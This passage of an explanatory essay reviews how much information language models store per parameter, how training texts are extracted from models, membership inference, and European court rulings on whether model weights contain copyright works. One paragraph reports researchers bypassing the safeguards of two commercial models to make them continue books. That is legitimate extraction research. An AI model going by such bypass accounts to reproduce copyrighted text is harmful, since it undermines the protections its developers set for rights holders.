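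For this reason Morris and colleagues define capacity as a property of the learning algorithm. It is the most information the algorithm can get into a model from any source of data. File size may be a poor guide to this capacity. In their measurements, moving from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubled the file size but raised the measured capacity by only 9%.

How a network is trained can change both how much it stores and how its storage appears to scale with its size. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They looked for the smallest width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) at which a network could learn every fact. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew as about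 the 0.75 power of the number of facts. When they tuned several more training settings, keeping the architecture and facts the same, it grew only as the logarithm of that number.

The logarithmic growth, which appears slower than even the √*N* theorems allow, covers only the parameters outside the token table. At the largest size, the network learned 49,920 facts and had only 4,617 of these parameters. Each fact's object was a random choice among 16,640 entities and so carried about 14 bits, for a total of about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can hold no more than 148,000 bits. Most of the information must therefore be in the token table, which has a row for every entity and contained 99% of the network's parameters. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues obtain between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the larger sizes, well within the counting limit.

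That figure is close to the perceptron's two bits per weight, but it doesn't follow from Cover's theorem. The theorem concerns a single flat boundary and yes/no labels, and its derivation doesn't apply to a transformer.

A size argument is stronger when it rests on file size than when it rests on measured capacity, because no training method can make a model store more than its file can hold. If a dataset of random answers would fit in the file but exceeds a measured capacity, the conclusion that the model has not stored all of it holds only as long as nobody finds a better way to train.

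### Spare capacity and generalisation

Researchers once treated excess capacity as a danger in itself. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* argues that a network's weights should contain less information than the answers it is trained to give if it is to generalise well from little data. One method the paper describes is to limit the number of connections and "hope that each weight does not have too much information in it".

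The worry has a sound basis, because a network that could have fitted any labels has, for each set of training examples, some settings that fit the examples perfectly and get new cases wrong. Cover calculated how often a perceptron's training examples leave the answer to a new input undecided, meaning that some boundaries that fit all the examples put the input on the "yes" side while others put it on the "no" side. By his formulas, this happens for about 96% of the labellings of 2,000 examples that a perceptron with 1,000 weights can fit.

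Many networks can fit arbitrary labels. According to Vardi and colleagues, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved in *Understanding deep learning (still) requires rethinking generalization* that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of *N* neurons can fit any labels on any *N* points. If a network can fit random labels as well as true ones, its capacity cannot explain why it does well on unseen cases after training on the true ones.

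Ample capacity also doesn't prevent a network from generalising. Experiments have found *double descent*, in which error on new data falls and then rises as models grow, but begins to fall again once the model is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Classical theory, as Kajitsuka and Sato describe it, predicted only the first fall and the rise.

How a network uses spare room seems to depend heavily on training. Basareh and colleagues also trained networks on facts that came in symmetrical pairs, such as "A is B's sibling" and "B is A's sibling". With thorough tuning, networks could learn these facts at a smaller width than random facts in every dataset of 360 facts or more, which suggests they were using the symmetry. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the symmetrical facts required as much width as the random ones.

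## How much trained transformers store in practice

Researchers measure how much of its capacity a trained network uses by training networks of various sizes on synthetic data whose information content they know exactly. They estimate how many bits each network has learned and divide by its number of parameters. The best-known results are about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter, though the figure can be far lower depending on the training conditions.

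### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on short biographies of fictional people. A program drew each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random from fixed lists, and the employer determined the city of work. The program then wrote these facts in six sentences, choosing each sentence from 50 templates and shuffling the order.

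The lists contained 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so the attributes of one person take

*log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits*

The network also has to learn which names are in use, out of 160 million possible ones. Picking one name from that list takes 27.3 bits. Even a network that has learned a million names perfectly can't predict which of them will come next, and that uncertainty accounts for 19.9 bits. The remaining 7.3 bits per name count as learned. A dataset of a million people contains about 55 million bits in all.

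Few networks get everything right, so the measurement has to give partial credit. It does this through the network's *loss*, which for a single fact is −log₂ of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that is certain of the right answer has a loss of zero, and one that gives it a probability of ½ has a loss of one bit. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss over only the tokens that carry facts, because predicting the words "She was employed in" requires no knowledge of the person. For *N* people, the amount stored is then

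*bits stored ≥ N × (27.3 − average loss on a name) + N × (47.6 − average loss on a person's attributes)*

A network that assigns equal probability to every combination of the listed values has a loss of 47.6 bits per person and counts as having stored nothing. If it assigns a probability of one in 1,024 to a person's full set of attributes, its loss falls to 10 bits, and it counts as having stored the other 37.6.

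Allen-Zhu and Li call this a bit-complexity lower bound. They prove that a network can't achieve such losses, on average over all the datasets the program might have generated, unless its weights can hold at least that many bits. The averaging is essential because, with a single fixed dataset, a designer could build the answers into the architecture and need no adjustable parameters.

The networks were versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with between one million and half a billion parameters. The datasets described between 10,000 and 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. A network learned nearly all of its dataset whenever storing the whole dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, about 30 million parameters are enough for the million people. The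 best networks also stored at least 2 bits per parameter when the researchers replaced the biographies with random identity codes and varied the number, length and alphabet of the codes.

Users could retrieve most of this knowledge by asking questions. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each network on questions about half of the people and then tested it on the other half. Only networks filled to their limit did noticeably worse at this than at completing the original biographies. Retrieval depended on the varied wording of the biographies. When each person had a single fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times, the networks stored nearly as many bits, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in earlier work that networks trained this way can answer almost no questions about what they have memorised. Bits per parameter therefore measures what the weights store, which can be much more than a user can retrieve.

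### Exposure and junk data

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, in any wording. A single pass through a web-sized corpus might include the capital of the United States a million times and an obscure person's birthday once.

The peak fell from 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to 1 bit after 100. Architecture also began to matter. With 1,000 exposures, Llama-style networks stored about as much as GPT-2, and so did networks without feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a transformer's main store of facts. With 100 exposures, the Llama design stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2, and removing the feed-forward blocks reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5. These designs seem to differ more in how fast they learn facts than in how many they can eventually hold.

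Real training data also contains a lot that a model doesn't need to know. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training tokens from biographies they wanted the network to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, too many for the network to learn much about any of them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this junk data reduced the useful knowledge stored from about 1 bit per parameter to about 0.05. Even with 1,000 exposures, the networks stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2 without the junk data.

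The networks learned almost nothing from the junk, so it took up little of the available space, but it slowed their learning of everything else. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm.

The researchers also reversed most of the damage by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The reduction in the amount stored shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training identified the token as a marker of useful text. A formatting decision that outsiders would probably never hear about therefore changed the amount stored tenfold in networks of the same size.

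### Rounding the weights and adding experts

Developers often shrink a trained model by *quantising* it, or rounding each parameter to a number that takes fewer bits. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their 16-bit networks to 8 bits, the networks lost almost nothing, even when they already held 2 bits per parameter. The rounded networks therefore held about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8 bits per parameter.

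Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. The rounding caused this loss, not a lack of space, since a 4-bit parameter has room for 2 bits of knowledge. The researchers used a standard software package to round the parameters after training, and they suggest that developers who want good 4-bit models may need to include rounding in the training. The 0.7 figure therefore describes one way of quantising, and the fact that gpt-oss-120b stores most of its parameters at about four bits isn't enough reason to apply the figure to that model.

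A mixture-of-experts model's capacity per parameter depends on whether we count all its parameters or only those each token uses. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each feed-forward block with 32 experts and sent every token through one of them, so each token used only 8.8% of the parameters. Peak capacity over all parameters fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures, to about 1.5 bits per parameter, and by a factor of 1.5 after 100. Counting only the active parameters would give about 17 bits each, which is more than a 16-bit parameter can hold, so the experts a token doesn't use must store a large share of the facts.

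Models in practical use provide some weak support for this. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small language models, after heavy quantisation, could still write rare words that they could no longer define. The two mixture-of-experts models in the study were resilient despite using few parameters per token, which the paper attributes to their larger stored capacity. Two models are limited evidence, and the paper warns against concluding that larger models are more robust in general.

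### Random strings

In a paper now titled *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained networks on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random. These strings contain no facts, grammar or other patterns that would help a network predict a new string, so whatever it learns about a particular string is unintended memorisation. Each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 11 bits to write down, so a string of 64 tokens takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

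When the researchers trained networks of one size on larger and larger collections, the total number of bits stored rose at first, because the networks could memorise everything. It then levelled off at an amount proportional to the number of parameters, averaging about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with a million parameters would level off at about 3.6 million bits, enough for about 5,100 of the strings in the example. If we trained it on 10,000 strings, it would still store about 3.6 million bits, or about half of each string on average.

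Measured storage was 3.51 bits per parameter in bfloat16 and 3.83 in float32, or about 22% of the bits in a 16-bit parameter and 12% of those in a 32-bit one.

Morris and colleagues describe the plateau as a lower bound on capacity. Each network can hold at least the amount it stored, but gradient descent doesn't always find the best possible weights, so another run with better settings might store more.

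Measurements of this kind can greatly underestimate what a network has learned. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also uses random strings, but it measures LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. This was the result on the largest dataset tested, so a larger dataset might have given a higher figure.

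On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same dataset gave a reading of zero, although the adapter had clearly learned the overall statistics of random tokens. This reduced the number of bits needed to encode a random string it had never seen from 1,068 to about 840. But such a string can be written in 704 bits without any memory of it, and the measure counts only savings below that level. None of the training strings fell below 704 bits in the 16,000 training steps allowed.

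### Width and the token table

In the experiments by Basareh and colleagues, the required width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, while the token table, which has a row for every entity, took over most of the storage. A network had to rank the right object first for every fact in the dataset when given the subject and relation. Each run could last up to 40,000 exposures per fact, 40 times the number in the biography experiment, and an automated search tried at least 120 combinations of training settings for each dataset.

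The smallest sufficient width rose from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. The curve that fitted best was

*width = 2.756 × ln(number of facts + 80.6) − 10.09*

so for large datasets, each doubling of the facts added about two to the width. A statistical test rejected the main alternative, a power law, but only because of the largest datasets. With no more than 6,240 facts, a power law fitted acceptably too.

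The parameters outside the token table grow with the square of the width, so they also increase very slowly. Leaving the table out of the count therefore inflates the figure more as the dataset grows.

| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters in the token table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
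| 1,560 | 10.3 | 79% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The last column is nearly constant for the larger datasets because the embedding table and the information in the dataset grow at about the same rate. There are three facts for every entity, so with *N* facts the table has about *N*/3 rows. Each row is as long as the network is wide, and the width grows as log *N*, so the table grows roughly as *N* log *N*. The information in the dataset also grows roughly as *N* log *N*, because each of the *N* facts picks an object from *N*/3 entities, which takes log₂(*N*/3) bits.

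Such a network can also store facts outside the table. In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues held the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary by a factor of 48, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Based on the published sizes, the table's share of the parameters fell from 99% to about 26%, but storage fell only from about 2.2 bits per parameter to about 1.8, so the rest of the network took over most of the storage.

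Adding layers at a fixed width of 8 gave similar results. One layer could memorise 730 facts and 16 layers could memorise 4,850, so capacity grew much more slowly than depth. But all seven depths stored between about 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter once we include the table. The deeper networks needed most of their training time to succeed, so longer runs might raise their figures.

A deployed model's vocabulary doesn't grow with the number of facts it learns. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and its input embedding table contains under 7% of its parameters. Basareh and colleagues note that they did not test whether the logarithmic rule holds when the size of the table is fixed, so we don't yet have a basis for using it to estimate how much such a model can store.

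They also suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier measurements indicated. Their GPT-2 results give little support to this, because those networks stored about as much per parameter as Allen-Zhu and Li's when all parameters are counted. Their results with OLMo-3, a more recent architecture, are better evidence. An OLMo-3 network with a width of 6 memorised 6,240 facts, while GPT-2 needed a width of more than 14 to do the same. That is about 5.3 bits per parameter if the OLMo-3 network uses one token table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 networks did, or about 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are above 2 bits per parameter, so 2 does not look like a general limit.

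### Why the figures differ

In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style networks on facts about invented people, each with four attributes, and looked for the smallest network that could recall 95% of the facts. Each additional fact required about 8.14 more parameters. An average fact in their data carries 7.8 bits, so the networks stored a little under 1 bit per additional parameter.

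| Experiment | Data | Exposures per item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 at the peak |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 | About 1 at the peak |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Fewer for larger datasets | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Basareh and colleagues, GPT-2 | Random facts | Up to 40,000 | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger datasets |
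| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, adapter only | Short runs | At least 2.00 |
| Houliston and colleagues | Invented biographies | Fewer for larger datasets | About 1 |

The number of times the network saw each fact probably explains the last row. Houliston and colleagues trained for at most 100,000 steps, with 128 samples per step. If every sample contained one fact, a network learning 100,000 facts saw each of them about 128 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also found 1 bit per parameter under similar conditions.

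Neither exposure nor tuning can explain why random strings gave 3.6 bits per parameter and random facts about 2. Basareh and colleagues tuned more thoroughly than Morris and colleagues, who tested the random strings, and they argue that limited tuning makes capacity look smaller than it is. If tuning were the main difference, the random strings should have given the lower figure.

The type of data is a more likely cause. In a random string, each token is a cue for the next, and every token counts towards the total. A network that stores facts has to find the right answer from a name and an attribute, wherever they occur. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn 50 ways of phrasing each attribute, which takes up parameters but doesn't count towards the total.

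The experiments also differ in how they score memorization. A network in the Basareh experiments failed if it got even one fact wrong, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every bit stored, including bits of partly memorized strings. A network trained on more than it can hold may store more in total than one that has to be perfect. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li also gave partial credit and never measured more than 2.3 bits per parameter. None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each one contributes is still unknown.

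The parameter count depends on what the researchers include. GPT-2's vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens, but the invented biographies use only 3,275 of them, so Allen-Zhu and Li left the unused rows of the token table out of their counts. This reduces the smallest standard version of GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. Counting the unused rows would lower 2 bits per parameter to 1.4 for that model. For a network with two layers and a width of 128, among the smallest they trained, it would make the parameter count about eight times larger.

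### An 8-billion-parameter model

A model the size of Llama 3.1 8B would hold 16 billion bits (2 GB) at 2 bits per parameter, or about 29 billion bits (3.6 GB) at 3.6 bits per parameter. These totals are an eighth and just under a quarter of the 16 GB file. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, so this is one bit for every 520 to 940 training tokens.

These estimates extrapolate from much smaller networks. The largest that Allen-Zhu and Li trained had about half a billion parameters, and the largest one-layer GPT-2 network in the Basareh experiments had about 320,000. Plausible values also extend beyond the range. The estimate from the biography experiment would be 1 GB if the model had seen each fact only 100 times, and Morris and colleagues regard the figure behind the 3.6 GB estimate as a lower bound.

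The total also has to cover everything the model has learned from its data, including grammar, programming languages and many other skills. In the synthetic experiments, the networks had almost nothing to learn except the content the researchers were measuring. A deployed model divides its capacity among many kinds of content, and a bits-per-parameter figure doesn't show how much goes to each.

Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits of knowledge. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, which they estimate contain 20.5 billion words. That would mean less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Even if they are right that the model has enough capacity, a developer would still have to expose it to each fact about 1,000 times and keep junk data from slowing the learning. Basareh and colleagues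 tested data in which some facts were far more common than others, and the required width grew in a similar way, but even their rarest fact appeared in every training step.

Real facts are also easier to store than random ones because they are related to each other. For example, Houliston and colleagues point out that a Japanese person is more likely to be over 60 than a Kenyan. When they added correlations to their invented data, smaller networks could learn the same number of facts. A model trained on real text may therefore store more facts than the random-data figures suggest. It may also store less about individual documents, since Morris and colleagues saw unintended memorisation fall on real text.

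The junk-data experiment illustrates how little of a model's capacity one kind of content can take up. After 100 exposures to biographies mixed with junk data, the networks stored about 0.05 bits of useful biography per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters would store about 50 MB of biographies, or about 500 MB if the developer had marked each biography with a special token.

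## Whether a model can be too small to have stored a given text

People who defend AI developers against copyright claims sometimes argue from a model's size that it cannot contain a particular work. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The training data carry far more information than the model can hold.
2. Therefore the model does not hold all of its training data.
3. Therefore the model does not hold this work.

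For a model like Llama 3.1 8B, step 1 is true and step 2 follows from it. Step 3 doesn't follow, because a model too small to store all of its training data can still store any one text from it.

### An average share and a whole novel

Llama 3.1 8B can store about 28.8 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Divided equally among 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. The first Harry Potter book has roughly 450,000 characters, or about 114,000 tokens. Its equal share is about 220 bits, or 27 bytes, which is too little to store the title *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in plain text.

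Now compare the novel with the model's total capacity. If a good language model can compress English prose to about one bit per character, the novel takes up 450,000 bits, or about 0.002% of the total. The model has room for 64,000 novels of this size. (The earlier figure of 75,000 novels assumed uncompressed text and used every bit of the file.)

Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the novel's share of storage only if every token gets the same amount. Nothing in training requires this, and a model may use thousands of times more capacity for one text than for another of the same length.

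The average would hardly show such uneven storage. If the model stored 1,000 novels in full, they would take up 450 million bits, less than 2% of its capacity, and the average for everything else would fall from 0.00192 to 0.00189 bits per token.

A model is too small to have stored a work if the work contains more information than the entire model can hold. At the measured rate, a network with 100,000 parameters stores about 360,000 bits, which is too little for the novel. This conclusion depends on the measured rate, because 100,000 parameters at 16 bits each take up 1.6 million bits, which would be enough for the novel. A work would have to be about 29 billion characters long to be too large for an 8-billion-parameter model.

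Size does support a weaker argument. Suppose the training data include a million novels of this length. The model can hold at most 64,000 of them in full, or 6.4%. If we knew nothing that distinguished the claimant's novel from the others, the probability that the model holds all of it would be at most 6.4%. But we usually know something, such as whether the novel is famous and widely copied. The calculation also doesn't rule out that the model holds a few chapters, which may be enough for a copyright claim.

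### Images recovered from a model with less than a byte for each

EFF calculated that the image generator Stable Diffusion has less than one byte per training image. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues nevertheless recovered training images from it in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). The recovered images included portraits and company logos, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

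As *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, they concentrated on captions whose images occurred many times in the training data. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate what share of all the training images Stable Diffusion holds. It does refute the claim that a model with less than a byte per training image can't hold any of those images.

The researchers also recovered 1,280 different images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images. They used several models trained on different parts of the collection, and could search the collection itself for matches. This result is weaker evidence against the argument from size, because the collection is so small that a model might have room for much of it.

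Removing duplicates before training doesn't always prevent copying. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", his term for outputs that reproduce a training image largely intact but match it clearly only after an investigator finds the original and masks out some regions. He reports that these still appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. One likely reason is that filters don't detect pictures with a shared design and different details as duplicates.

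### Books recovered from language models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the average for books. It covers more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it produced almost the whole book nearly word for word.

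At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store about 252 billion bits. Dividing these equally among 15 trillion tokens would give the Harry Potter book about 1,900 bits, or 0.4% of the 450,000 bits needed to store it. Someone relying on this average would have concluded that the model had stored only a few hundred words of the book.

A model with room for 64,000 novels hasn't necessarily stored any particular one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found no sign that the model had stored the book in most of the cases they tested. The outcome varied with both the book and the model, so neither a claimant nor a developer can settle a dispute by citing a result for a different book.

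Safeguards make commercial products harder to test. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover books from four of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book from its opening when asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. This initial test accepted a loose match, so passing it shows less than a word-for-word copy would, and they note that extraction does not always succeed. Still, a model's refusal to recite a book is no evidence that its weights lack the text.

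### Why some works get more than their share

Duplication is the best-documented reason. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* reports that in large models such as Stable Diffusion, how often an image occurs in the training data clearly correlates with how often researchers can extract it. Removing duplicates reduced memorisation. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies also support this, since their networks stored about twice as much after 1,000 exposures to each fact as after 100.

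The average also understates the capacity available to a repeated text, because the 15 trillion tokens include duplicates and the calculation gives every copy a separate share. If a novel occurred 1,000 times in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, its copies' shares would total about 220,000 bits, almost half of what one complete copy requires. With 70 billion parameters, the shares of about 235 copies would be enough for the whole novel. A famous book could therefore fit in the weights even if training did divide capacity equally.

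But a model can also memorise uncommon text. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on English web text with all duplicates removed, and the text exceeded what the model had capacity to memorise. The passages it memorised most tended to be those with the rarest words. One was a line of Japanese with the highest rarity score in the training set, and the model could produce all of it from a single token. Of the twenty most memorised passages, seventeen contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew.

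(The paper gives the size of this training set as both 65,536 and 260,000 passages. Only the larger figure fits the description. With 64 tokens per passage, the smaller set would exceed the model's capacity of about 72 million bits only if each token carried more than 17 bits.)

A language model can predict much of an ordinary English sentence from patterns it learned from other text. A model trained mostly on English has few such patterns for Japanese, so it can reduce its error on a Japanese sentence only by storing something specific to that sentence. Morris and colleagues compared how much models of equal capacity compressed individual training examples. The amounts clustered closely around the average for random strings but varied much more for text. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has stored of a particular document, though it is a reasonable guide for a random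 string.

Accurate learning may require a model to memorise rare examples. The standard theoretical works on this are Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) and *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* by Brown and colleagues (2021). Suppose a program has to name birds in photographs, and each of 1,000 rare species accounts for one photograph in 100,000. Together, these species make up 1% of all photographs. In a training set of 100,000 photographs, about 370 of the rare species will appear exactly once. A program that discards whatever it has seen only once will fail on those species in future, losing almost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. There is no way to tell in advance which of the single examples will be useful, so the program has to memorise the useless ones as well.

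Remembering that a photograph shows a particular species is very different from storing the photograph. Morris and colleagues explain that Feldman's definition of memorisation applies to models that assign labels, and mostly concerns the link between an example and its label. Brown and colleagues' title refers to a more demanding case, in which the learner has to keep details that don't matter for the task. Morris and colleagues say this work shows that unintended memorisation plays a role in successful learning on "certain tasks". Both works weaken the assumption that a model short of space will keep only general patterns and drop individual cases, but neither is reason to assume that a language model has stored a particular rare book.

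### Telling whether a text was in the training data

A claimant may also want to show that a developer trained on her work at all. *Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from a model whether a given text was in its training data. The standard method relies on models' tendency to predict their training text slightly better than similar text they weren't trained on. The investigator measures the model's loss on each text, chooses a cutoff, and labels every text with a loss below the cutoff as training data.

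Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how well this works from their experiments with small models. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines two proportions: how many of the texts labelled as training data really were, and how many of the real training texts the method found. In their tests, guessing at random scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The formula is

*F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))]*

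where *r* is the amount of training data relative to the model's capacity, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score is close to 1 when the training set is small for the model, and falls towards 0.5 as the training set grows. (The printed version of the formula has the ratio upside down, with capacity divided by data. Using the published constants, that would make the method more successful as the training set grew, contrary to the results in the paper.)

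Morris and colleagues tested the formula on two larger models. They calculated the training-set sizes that should produce scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, then trained the models on sets of those sizes.

| Model | Training examples | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.56 billion parameters | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.56 billion parameters | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
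| GPT-2 XL, 1.56 billion parameters | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |

The paper describes the predictions as generally within 1.5 points, or 0.015, of the true score. This is generous, since one of the six is off by more than 0.09. But the formula gets the overall trend right for models much larger than most of those used to derive it.

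Morris and colleagues say that the formula implies a score of about 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and that all contemporary language models are past this point. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. If the formula holds at that scale, an investigator will learn almost nothing about a typical text in the training data by comparing losses. Other methods might do better, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training setups.

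The prediction applies to the average training example, so it can be misused in the same way as the average storage budget. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 200 tokens per parameter, so the predicted score for a typical text would be close to chance. But a model that recites almost all of a novel must have trained on the novel's text, whether from one complete copy or from many excerpts.

An investigator may also be able to detect that a text was in the training data even when the model can't reproduce it. In some of the experiments, membership inference scored 0.97 even though the model could not complete any of the training passages tested. Showing that a developer trained on a book therefore does not prove that the model contains it.

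### What the courts have decided

In November 2025, an English court and a German court reached opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copyright works.

In the English case, Getty Images accused Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, of taking 12 million images from Getty's website to train the model. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Getty dropped its claim about copying in training while the trial was under way. Getty still argued that offering the model to British users amounted to importing unlawful copies. The main question was therefore whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" under English law.

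In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided that the model was not an infringing copy. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports that she accepted that an intangible object such as a model can be an "article" under the law. But she held that an infringing copy must be or contain a reproduction of the work. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She described them as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

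That reason doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It also doesn't settle whether someone can recover a work from the weights. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B are a product of training too, and a user can get almost a whole novel out of them. The judge ruled on Getty's pictures and the evidence before her, so her ruling doesn't conflict with the experiments that recovered other images from Stable Diffusion.

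Getty did win a limited part of its trademark claim, because some generated images carried its watermark. This resembles the results of the extraction experiments, since a watermark repeated across a picture agency's images appears in the training data far more often than any one picture.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point in December 2025. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called it a novel question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, and Pinsent Masons discusses the appeal's limits in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal may not lead to any new findings about what the weights hold, because it concerns the meaning of "infringing copy".

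A week after the Getty ruling, Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society that had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to very simple requests, such as a question about the refrain of a named song. The headnotes to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) state that a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. They also state that memorisation in the model is a reproduction under German copyright law, because the work is physically fixed there and a user can make it perceptible indirectly. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that an exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training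 of the model.

OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify the specific data in the model that made up each lyric. The court rejected this, according to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, and drew a comparison with MP3 files, which discard some of the original sound but still let a listener recognise the song. The judges said that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On this approach, a model's parameter count hardly matters once someone has shown that it outputs the lyrics.

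Critics of the ruling have raised model size again, but the capacity estimate they cite gives them little support. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post about the case, argues that a model's potential to reproduce a work doesn't automatically mean that the model stores it, and cites the estimate of "only about 3.6 bits" per parameter. The post complains that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. At one bit per character, such a chorus takes about 150 bits, which is the measured capacity of roughly 40 parameters.

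A better objection would be that the fragments are short, because models can sometimes complete short passages they have never seen. For the lyrics, an investigator could check this by asking a model for the refrains of songs released after its training ended. A model probably could not often produce a correct 25-word refrain for such a song from its title alone.

OpenAI has appealed the ruling. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reported the company's position that the ruling rests on a misunderstanding, because its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of training data that a user can simply retrieve. The experiments on Llama 3.1 70B show that a model can do both, because the statistical relationships it learns can be specific enough to one text to reproduce it.

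In the American case Kadrey v. Meta, the court did not analyse whether the model's weights were a copy. According to Taylor Wessing, the court considered memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the authors' books, and it found little proof that the model reproduced them.

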